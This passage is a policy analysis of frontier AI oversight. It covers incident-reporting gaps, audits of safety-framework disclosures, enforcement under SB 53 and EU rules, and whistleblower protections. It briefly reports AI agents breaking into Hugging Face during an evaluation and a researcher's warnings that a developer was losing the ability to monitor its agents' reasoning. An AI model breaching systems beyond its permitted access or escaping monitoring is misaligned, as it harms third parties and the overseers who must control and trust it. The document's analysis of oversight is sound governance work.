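On 18 September 2026 the think tank GovAI published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Kara observes that the public learned about the year's incidents from independent researchers, developers, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already required reports. He concludes that existing regimes have important gaps, both in bringing incidents to light and in learning from them.

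The brief makes seven recommendations. Three of them would widen the duty to report or make companies more willing to do so:

- Mandatory reports should include near misses.
- They should cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Governments should pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

Counting near misses would give an indicator many more events. A regime that counts only catastrophes may wait years for its first data point, which would then be of little use as a warning. Near misses can also show, before anyone is hurt, which safeguard keeps failing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of incidents, though it notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

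Explicit coverage of training and evaluation would have mattered in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. SB 53 partly excludes evaluations, and the European rules may not cover them if the model is unreleased.

Kara also recommends that developers be required to preserve specified data and that governments require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Both measures should raise the share of incidents that companies detect. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious events and help establish what a company knew and when, which the reviewers of the Hugging Face breach had agreed not to assess. Developers would also have to plan repairs, show that they had made them, and share the lessons with the industry.

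If a legislature adopted these ideas, the number of reports would jump. Analysts should keep a separate count under the old definition for several years, or they will mistake better access to information for a safety crisis.

### Objections to wider reporting

A developer that runs thousands of agents may block hundreds of improper commands every day. If each one counted as a near miss, officials might overlook the few that mattered. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's regime for years. A narrower definition of a near miss would help. Hoefer explains that the federal practices of October 2026 count an event as a near miss only if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, which companies could anonymise and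 aggregate.

Industry groups also object to the cost. Chamber of Progress, a technology association, complained that SB 53 would make developers spend heavily on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That argument is weaker against reporting near misses, because they have actually happened. But engineers would still need time to reconstruct them, and developers with the best monitoring would spend more than careless ones because they would find more near misses to write up.

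Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think New York's law already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend common standards for incidents and infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. A short standard form would work well for measurement, since tracking a trend requires only the date, the type of event, its severity and the stage of development.

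Reports can also leak, which matters more for near misses because a detailed report may describe a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. Developers could send a brief notice first and withhold the technical method until they have fixed the flaw. But Arnold and Llerena argue that keeping information strictly within an agency that has little authority brings the burden of reporting without most of the benefit.

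Legal risk is the hardest objection to answer. Companies that fear a candid report will be used against them in court may write vaguely, decide that an event does not qualify, or not look hard for incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed liability safe harbours in 2024 to reduce this fear.

Aviation shows how such protection can work. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because it recognised that people would be less willing to trust the system if the FAA, which enforces the rules, ran it. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

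This arrangement is harder to apply to frontier AI. A pilot who files a report is hard to identify among thousands of others, but there are so few frontier developers that a reader could often guess which one had filed. The states also have not separated reporting from enforcement. Illinois sends incident reports directly to its attorney general, who can sue the company, and California allows Cal OES to share reports with other state agencies.

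A broad safe harbour could also leave victims worse off. If reporting the Hugging Face breach had shielded OpenAI from liability, it might have blocked a legitimate claim for damage to another company. A narrower rule would stop courts from using the report as evidence but leave the underlying logs and conduct open to investigation. This would protect developers less, and they might remain guarded. That is a reason to pilot the rule and compare the detail and timing of reports before and after.

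## Whether developers comply and governments enforce: evidence from audits of disclosure

Officials learn little from a report if the developer left out the important parts or described its tests inaccurately. "Compliance" covers four questions: whether the developer published or filed the document, whether it did so on time, whether the document is complete, and whether it is accurate.

Suppose Tamarack, the fictional developer, releases its coding model in July and posts a transparency report the same morning. The report covers every item on the statutory list and states that engineers monitored the model around the clock while the company used it internally, but nobody monitored it at weekends. Anyone who checked only the company's website would find a complete report, published on time, and would not discover that the monitoring claim is false.

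| Question | What outsiders can check | What needs inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Published? | Whether the framework or transparency report is on the website | Whether confidential reports reached the agency |
| On time? | The release date against dated copies of the page | When the developer discovered an incident or finished a risk assessment |
| Complete? | Whether each required topic appears | Whether redactions are justified, and what the developer left out |
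| True? | Contradictions between the developer's own documents | Whether tests, safeguards and monitoring were as described |

False statements are also hard to punish. SB 53 bans them, but it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. To prove a breach, the state may need to show what the developer's staff knew when they wrote the report.

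According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks of whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited because most frameworks were new, public information was scarce and standardised external audits were lacking.

### What developers have published

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. At least two of them have written separate documents for the new laws. Anthropic announced its document in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), less than two weeks before the act, SB 53, took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents.

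When a company has two frameworks, a coder has to establish which one the law makes binding. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy is more detailed than its compliance framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding measures attached to them. On this account, the law binds Anthropic only to its vague promises and leaves the detailed ones voluntary. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues, but SB 53 does give companies a reason to be vague.

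It is harder to judge whether a disclosure is complete than whether it was published, because the law lists topics without saying how much detail each one needs. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), a Stanford-hosted study, graded SB 53 against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. It concludes that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do but does not verify that they do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks themselves, using 65 criteria for the quality of a company's risk management, so a framework could score badly and still be lawful.

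There is no agreed checklist for disclosures about models that companies use only in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds little guidance on the specific information developers should provide, and proposes four categories: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Until regulators adopt a list like this, two careful coders could disagree about whether the same summary is complete.

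Disclosures published under California law can contain little information. AB 2013, a separate law that took effect at the same time as SB 53, requires developers to document their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents. OpenAI's is short and describes its sources in general terms, such as public data and data from partners, and Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services. An index that recorded only whether companies published a document would give all three the same score.

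### Changes that developers don't announce

Developers may weaken a complete framework within months. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks to see whether readers could learn what had changed from the company's own changelog or announcement. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered a duty or how firmly the developer was committed.

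In the eight revisions measured this way, the developers' accounts did not clearly identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%). For 134 of these, the accounts mentioned the type of commitment but not what had changed or in which direction. They omitted the other 118, or 30% of all material changes. These figures exclude xAI's revisions because xAI published no account of them.

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

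Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers were less likely to announce these changes clearly than changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to just under half, so the 75% figure does not show that frameworks became weaker overall.

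One limit of these measurements is that language models did most of the coding, and all of them were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Another is that Zhu settled the disputed cases and no second person coded independently. Two further Claude models agreed poorly with the final codes on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6). They agreed in 94% of cases on the simpler question of whether the account mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is safer to use than the 64%.

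An unannounced change is not necessarily a breach, because neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires developers to list every commitment they change. Zhu recommends such a list. When a large developer materially modifies its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The EU Code asks signatories for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The share of unannounced changes was 60% in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

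Anyone can repeat this kind of audit as long as the old versions are still available. Anthropic's compliance framework lists changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its portal, so readers cannot check the list. The EU's AI Office should still be able to compare versions, because signatories must send it each update within five business days.

### Disputes over whether developers kept their promises

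The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI classified as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden capabilities for models with this rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

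OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It had clarified this in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

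The dispute is partly about what the framework meant, which outsiders can settle by reading it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find it ambiguous. The dispute is also about whether the model could work independently for long periods, and settling that would require the test results and probably access to the model. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

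In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts similarly asked whether the internal models involved had already reached "Critical", the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this from Fortune (2026). The models were unreleased, so outsiders had no system card to consult.

The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September that are easier to check. OpenAI's May framework provides for every new model to receive a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI did assess the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does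 not cover loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match regulatory requirements. The system cards show that tiers are missing, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally and left them out, which would be a gap in disclosure, or never assigned any, which would mean the company had not followed its own procedure.

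A dispute at Google was over whether a new assessment was due. In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluation when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along, though only Google's internal records could confirm this. If so, the public had used the new model for seven days without a report.

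These cases are too few to estimate a compliance rate. Most come from one watchdog, which chose what to investigate, and no court or regulator has ruled on any of them. A coder should enter them as "alleged, disputed" and note which of the four questions each one concerns.

### Auditors as a check on truth

Independent auditors could answer some of these questions without making the evidence public. An auditor at OpenAI could read the Safety Advisory Group's records on GPT-5.3-Codex, compare them with the system card and look for unpublished risk tiers. Illinois will require annual audits with this kind of access from 2028.

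California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require frontier developers to hire them. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set qualification and independence rules for "independent verification organizations", which will evaluate AI systems against applicable laws and standards. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling covered audits. According to a review by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq, auditors' duties start in 2029 and include keeping audit records for at least ten years. CalMatters reports that Newsom has since sped up the implementation of both laws.

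The retention rule could matter because, if an incident in 2031 cast doubt on an audit from 2029, investigators could check the auditor's records for warning signs.

Auditors need a standard to check a developer against, and under current laws the developer largely writes its own. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit of its compliance framework because the framework requires so little. She points to financial auditing, where an expert board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst she cites, sees SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards. Both arguments can be right. An audit of a vague framework can still catch a false statement about which tests a company ran, but it cannot show that the tests were adequate.

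### New York City's missing audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

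The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the outcome, such as by counting for more than any other factor. An employer could reasonably say that its recruiters read every application and treat the software's score as one factor among several. An investigator could test that claim only by seeing how the recruiters work. Some employers probably did break the law, but all three groups look the same from outside, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

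The search found published audits from 18 of the 391 employers. This establishes little about compliance, because the rate could be anywhere from 4.6%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only those 18.

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8, and American regulators traditionally treat anything lower as a warning sign. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not cover them, or to stop using the tool.

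SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue, so frontier developers have less room to argue that they are exempt. But the public can rarely check the computing figure, and developers still decide whether an update counts as a substantial modification, as in the dispute over Deep Think. From 2027, registers in New York and Illinois will let outsiders be much more confident that something is wrong when a registered developer has no framework on its website.

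### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty action under SB 53. Its suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, rests on older law. The office may have investigations it has not disclosed. Private parties cannot sue over the disclosure duties in its place, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws, which take effect in January 2027.

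The European Commission has gone further, issuing binding requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. A request is evidence that officials are using their right to demand information, but not a finding that a provider has broken the rules. To follow up on a request, a coder would need to know what the Commission asked, when the answer was due and whether the provider answered in full.

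An agency's capacity to ask such questions depends on its staff, and the available figures are poor. The Commission put the AI Office at more than 125 people in 2025, but they also fund research and promote the use of AI. Cal OES mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York's new office is part of a bank and insurance regulator, so the total budget of either parent agency would be almost useless as a measure of its resources for AI. The staff and money assigned to frontier developers would be a better measure, but neither state appears to publish those figures. Court filings give a rough indication of legal resources. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers below the attorney general, though they may all have other cases.

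### What an absence of fines can mean

A regulator may have issued no fines because every developer is obeying the law, or because it hasn't checked whether they are. Fines may also be too small to be worth pursuing. Gallagher contrasts SB 53's $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time. Or the law may be so weak that developers can withhold important information without breaking it. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

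New York City is an example of the last possibility. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the hiring law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied heavily on complaints but received only two in two years. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and the public similarly rarely knows what a developer's internal model has done.

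Four measures would help tell these situations apart: inspections opened, questions asked, corrections obtained and time to resolution. A regulator should also count serious problems that involved no violation, which are the best sign of a weak law. The following agencies are invented, and none has issued a fine.

| | Agency A | Agency B | Agency C | Agency D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections opened | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
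| Questions asked | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Questions answered in full | 88 | 85 | None asked | 86 |
| Corrections obtained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Serious problems that broke no rule | 0 | 10 | Unknown | 1 |
| Median days to resolution | 40 | 45 | No cases | 75 |

Agency A's developers seem to be complying, though its clean record would mean much less if they had answered only 20 of its 90 questions. Agency B has found ten serious problems that it can do nothing about, so its law is probably too weak. Agency C has not checked whether its developers comply. Agency D found breaches and persuaded developers to fix them, which would not show up in a count of fines.

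The regulator should count an inspection as open once officials begin to check whether a named developer has met a particular duty, and it should count routine checks separately from those that follow a complaint. A correction is a change the developer makes after officials contact it, such as filing a late report or publishing a missing risk tier. Time to resolution runs from the opening of a case to its close. The regulator should also publish the number and age of open cases, because it could otherwise appear fast by closing easy cases and leaving the rest open.

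Regulators could publish these figures once a year without naming anyone, which would make it harder for readers to guess who was under inspection. A larger problem is that an agency judged on the number of its inspections can open trivial ones to raise the count. New York City's department could truthfully have reported 32 reviews, and the figure would have seemed adequate until someone repeated the reviews. A second team should therefore recheck a random sample of closed cases each year, and the regulator should publish how many breaches the first team missed.

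## Whether whistleblower protections are usable and used: evidence from surveys and case files

Employees who worked weekends at Tamarack, the fictional developer, would have known that nobody was monitoring its model, despite what the company wrote in its transparency report. Employees see failed tests, overruled warnings and models that exist only inside the company. They can also tell officials when a required report is missing or incomplete, which officials cannot learn from the reports alone.

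Whistleblower protections are usable if they cover the people who have relevant information, and if those people know about the protections and trust them. There is much less evidence on whether anyone has used them than on whether they are usable.

### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill, and the reporting duties for developers came later. The March 2025 version was titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" and would have changed only the state's government and labour codes.

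The final law works alongside an older one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which lets any employee report a suspected violation of law to a government agency. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 made this right more useful by creating new duties for developers, which gave employees more violations they could report. For example, a Tamarack accountant could report the monitoring claim if she had reasonable cause to believe that it violated SB 53's ban on materially false statements.

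SB 53 protects employees who report a danger when no law has been broken only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger to public health or safety must be specific and substantial and must result from a catastrophic risk, so the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage also applies. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof.

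Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, the public, outside evaluators or Cal OES, although employees can still report violations to Cal OES under the older law.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. LawAI points out that the law does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify the employee, which could be easy if only a small team may use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet the stricter "reasonable cause" standard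 to have a retaliation claim under SB 53.

If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue and ask for an order that takes effect while the case continues. When ruling on that request, the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. LawAI puts the government penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

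### The criticism that SB 53 leaves most people out

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that the definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and staff whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. She also calls the damage threshold unprecedented in whistleblower law, and notes that the law does not spell out back pay or damages and permits arbitration agreements.

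According to LawAI's analysis, all employees can report violations, and most of those whose work relates to AI safety are probably also protected when they report dangers. The people responsible for managing these risks are the best placed to judge them, so their reports may be better informed. Employees can also seek remedies under other California laws, and LawAI says an employee who sued successfully would be entitled to damages.

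LawAI shares the concern about the threshold, noting that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. SB 53 also makes no exception for public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

Much of the dispute depends on which right people are counting. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and 1,500 contractors. All the employees, or 77% of the workforce, can report a violation, but only covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law. On a narrow reading, these are the 400 safety staff (6% of the workforce). On a broad reading that includes information security, there are 2,000 of them (31%). An indicator should give figures for both rights. The contractors have neither right, and LawAI notes that developers often use contractors to test the safety of their models.

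Newsom's November 2026 recommendations, which are still proposals, would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. An engineer could then resign before reporting and still be protected. But an evaluator such as METR may not have the kind of contract a new law would cover, so legislators would need to specify whether its staff are protected.

### Europe and Congress

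The EU's AI Office has its own anonymous reporting tool, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates to November 2025. The EU's Whistleblower Directive began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation on 2 August 2026. The tool was therefore available for just over eight months before the Directive covered these breaches, so a coder should date the tool and the protection separately.

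The Directive covers employees, former workers, job applicants and contractors' staff. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which matters in an industry where spouses often work for neighbouring companies. It protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act in time or there is imminent danger. The authority that receives a report normally has three months to give feedback. But member states implement these rules through national law, and an engineer in San Francisco might find them hard to enforce against her employer.

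Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer its standard to California's because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring a catastrophe. They use the Hugging Face breach as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the breach and warned a government body.

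| | California, SB 53 and Labor Code | EU Whistleblower Directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees; only covered employees for lawful dangers | Employees, contractors, former staff and applicants | Current and former employees, contractors |
| What they can report | Violations, and dangers of catastrophic scale | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | AI security vulnerabilities, violations, and substantial and specific dangers |
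| Protection for going public | None expressly | In limited circumstances | Not its main purpose; covers reports inside and outside the company |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |

Sources differ on whether Grassley's bill covers contractors. Luskin and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) say it does, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed for the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. It will lapse in January with the current Congress, though the year-end defence bill was still another possible route at the start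 of December.

### What staff know and trust

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, is surveying employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to AIWI, the questions cover awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. The core survey takes five minutes and the extended one takes ten. Coventry University helped develop the questions, and its ethics board approved them. AIWI plans to publish a report but has so far described only the survey's design.

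It is difficult to verify that anonymous respondents work at these companies. AIWI uses trivia that only insiders should know and checks for contradictory answers. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Nervous employees who notice this inconsistency might abandon the survey.

Low participation would leave the results very uncertain. If 200 of 4,000 employees responded and 120 of them distrusted their company's channel, that would be 60% of respondents, but the share among all employees could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, depending on what the other 3,800 think. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, and the most frightened may not respond at all. The survey is also open only to employees, so it will not measure what contractors know.

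AIWI's earlier interviews suggest low awareness and trust. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* said they were "not well-informed" about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using official channels. Such remarks help in writing survey questions, but they can't show how common these views are.

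Studies of the wider industry describe similar problems. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* attributes engineers' failure to act on the risks they see to workplace culture, and the university's researchers plan a larger survey to test this. Neither finding measures trust in legal channels, and how freely engineers raise concerns at work may not show whether they know they can contact the attorney general or would do so.

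### Company policies

AIWI expects employees to raise most risks internally first, so the companies' own rules also matter. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German association supporting AIWI's campaign for openness, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. This count is now out of date, because Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes some companies as publishing policies and embracing legal protections. It also reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

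AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, and that companies in other industries publish both their policies and figures on how well the policies work. The figures matter more for an indicator, because a company may promise confidentiality and a prompt investigation in its policy, but only outcome data can show how many employees who raised concerns received an answer or kept their jobs.

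A reviewer should also check who runs the channel. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process without defining the word. LawAI warns that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a complaint.

### Cases from 2024 to 2026

The best-known early case concerned OpenAI's exit agreements. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal. Several current OpenAI employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation,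 according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

Dismissals are harder to classify. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, but does not establish what they allegedly leaked. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

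In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really dismissed for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) sees the dismissals as evidence that self-policing fails, although Koch founded AIWI and campaigns on the issue.

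OpenAI denies retaliating. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a company statement that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also said it would continue to work with outside assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that the company agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter. A company does need to control confidential material, and outsiders have not seen the investigation, so the right code for this case is "dismissal, retaliation alleged, disputed".

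The effect on colleagues matters for government access to information even if OpenAI's account is correct. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers say they fear that the company's communications had made colleagues "afraid to speak". Surveys before and after such an event could test this claim, but no comparable results from before October are public.

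AIWI reviewed the cases of six named whistleblowers and found that all had tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. The six included Shane Jones, who raised concerns about Microsoft's image generator, and Timnit Gebru, who left Google after a dispute over AI ethics research. Employees who give up, or whose managers fix the problem, rarely become known cases, so the review does not show that going outside usually works.

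### Public protest and protected disclosure

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that employees at several companies then met to organise, and that some urged executives to pause development. In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

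Officials can read such public statements and may learn from them what to ask about, but a protected disclosure can give them the test result or internal message itself. The table applies only SB 53's whistleblower section to the recent cases, and other laws might protect some of the same conduct.

| Act | Recipient | Protected by SB 53's whistleblower section? |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's public statements | The public | No: not a listed recipient |
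| Employees' interviews with Mills | A journalist | No: not a listed recipient |
| Korbak's discussions with METR | An outside evaluator | No: not a listed recipient |
| Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring | OpenAI staff | Possibly, if he was a covered employee, the recipient had the right authority and the warning met the danger standard |

None of the four is known to have involved a report to the state, so they belong in a separate count of public warnings. Counting them as whistleblowing would suggest that California's protected channel was busy. If public warnings rose while protected reports stayed at zero, it might mean that employees were worried but found the official route unsuitable.

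### What finance can teach

Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected employees of American listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. They bring retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, which investigates before any hearing. In 2007 the law professor Richard Moberly published a study of more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those that went to an administrative judge. Many lost because of limits on who and what the law covered, before anyone had fully weighed whether the employer had retaliated. Department figures for later years also show few findings for employees and many more settlements.

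These results support Luskin's worry about narrow definitions. SB 53 uses much the same burden of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley, and that generous standard did not help employees whose claims fell outside Sarbanes-Oxley. A low success rate can also reflect weak claims, and counting only formal wins leaves out employees who settled on good terms.

The base rate is a reason not to read much into the first AI cases. If each claim independently had a 3.6% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that none of the first five succeeded and a 48% chance that none of the first 20 did.

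The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, received about 3,000 tips in the 2012 financial year and nearly 25,000 in 2024. But two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, so an indicator should count people as well as reports. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, while SB 53 offers no such payment. By the end of the 2024 financial year, the SEC had received more than 100,000 tips and made awards to fewer than 500 people. Neither the volume of tips nor the award rate is a sound basis for forecasts about a few AI companies in California.

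Whistleblower reports under financial law may still become a larger source of government information about AI, even without any change to AI law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that public distrust and rapid adoption make AI-related whistleblowing more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within the next year. Their employees would then gain Sarbanes-Oxley protection for reporting suspected fraud against investors, which could include false claims about safety.

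### Measures of usability and use

| Measure | What to record |
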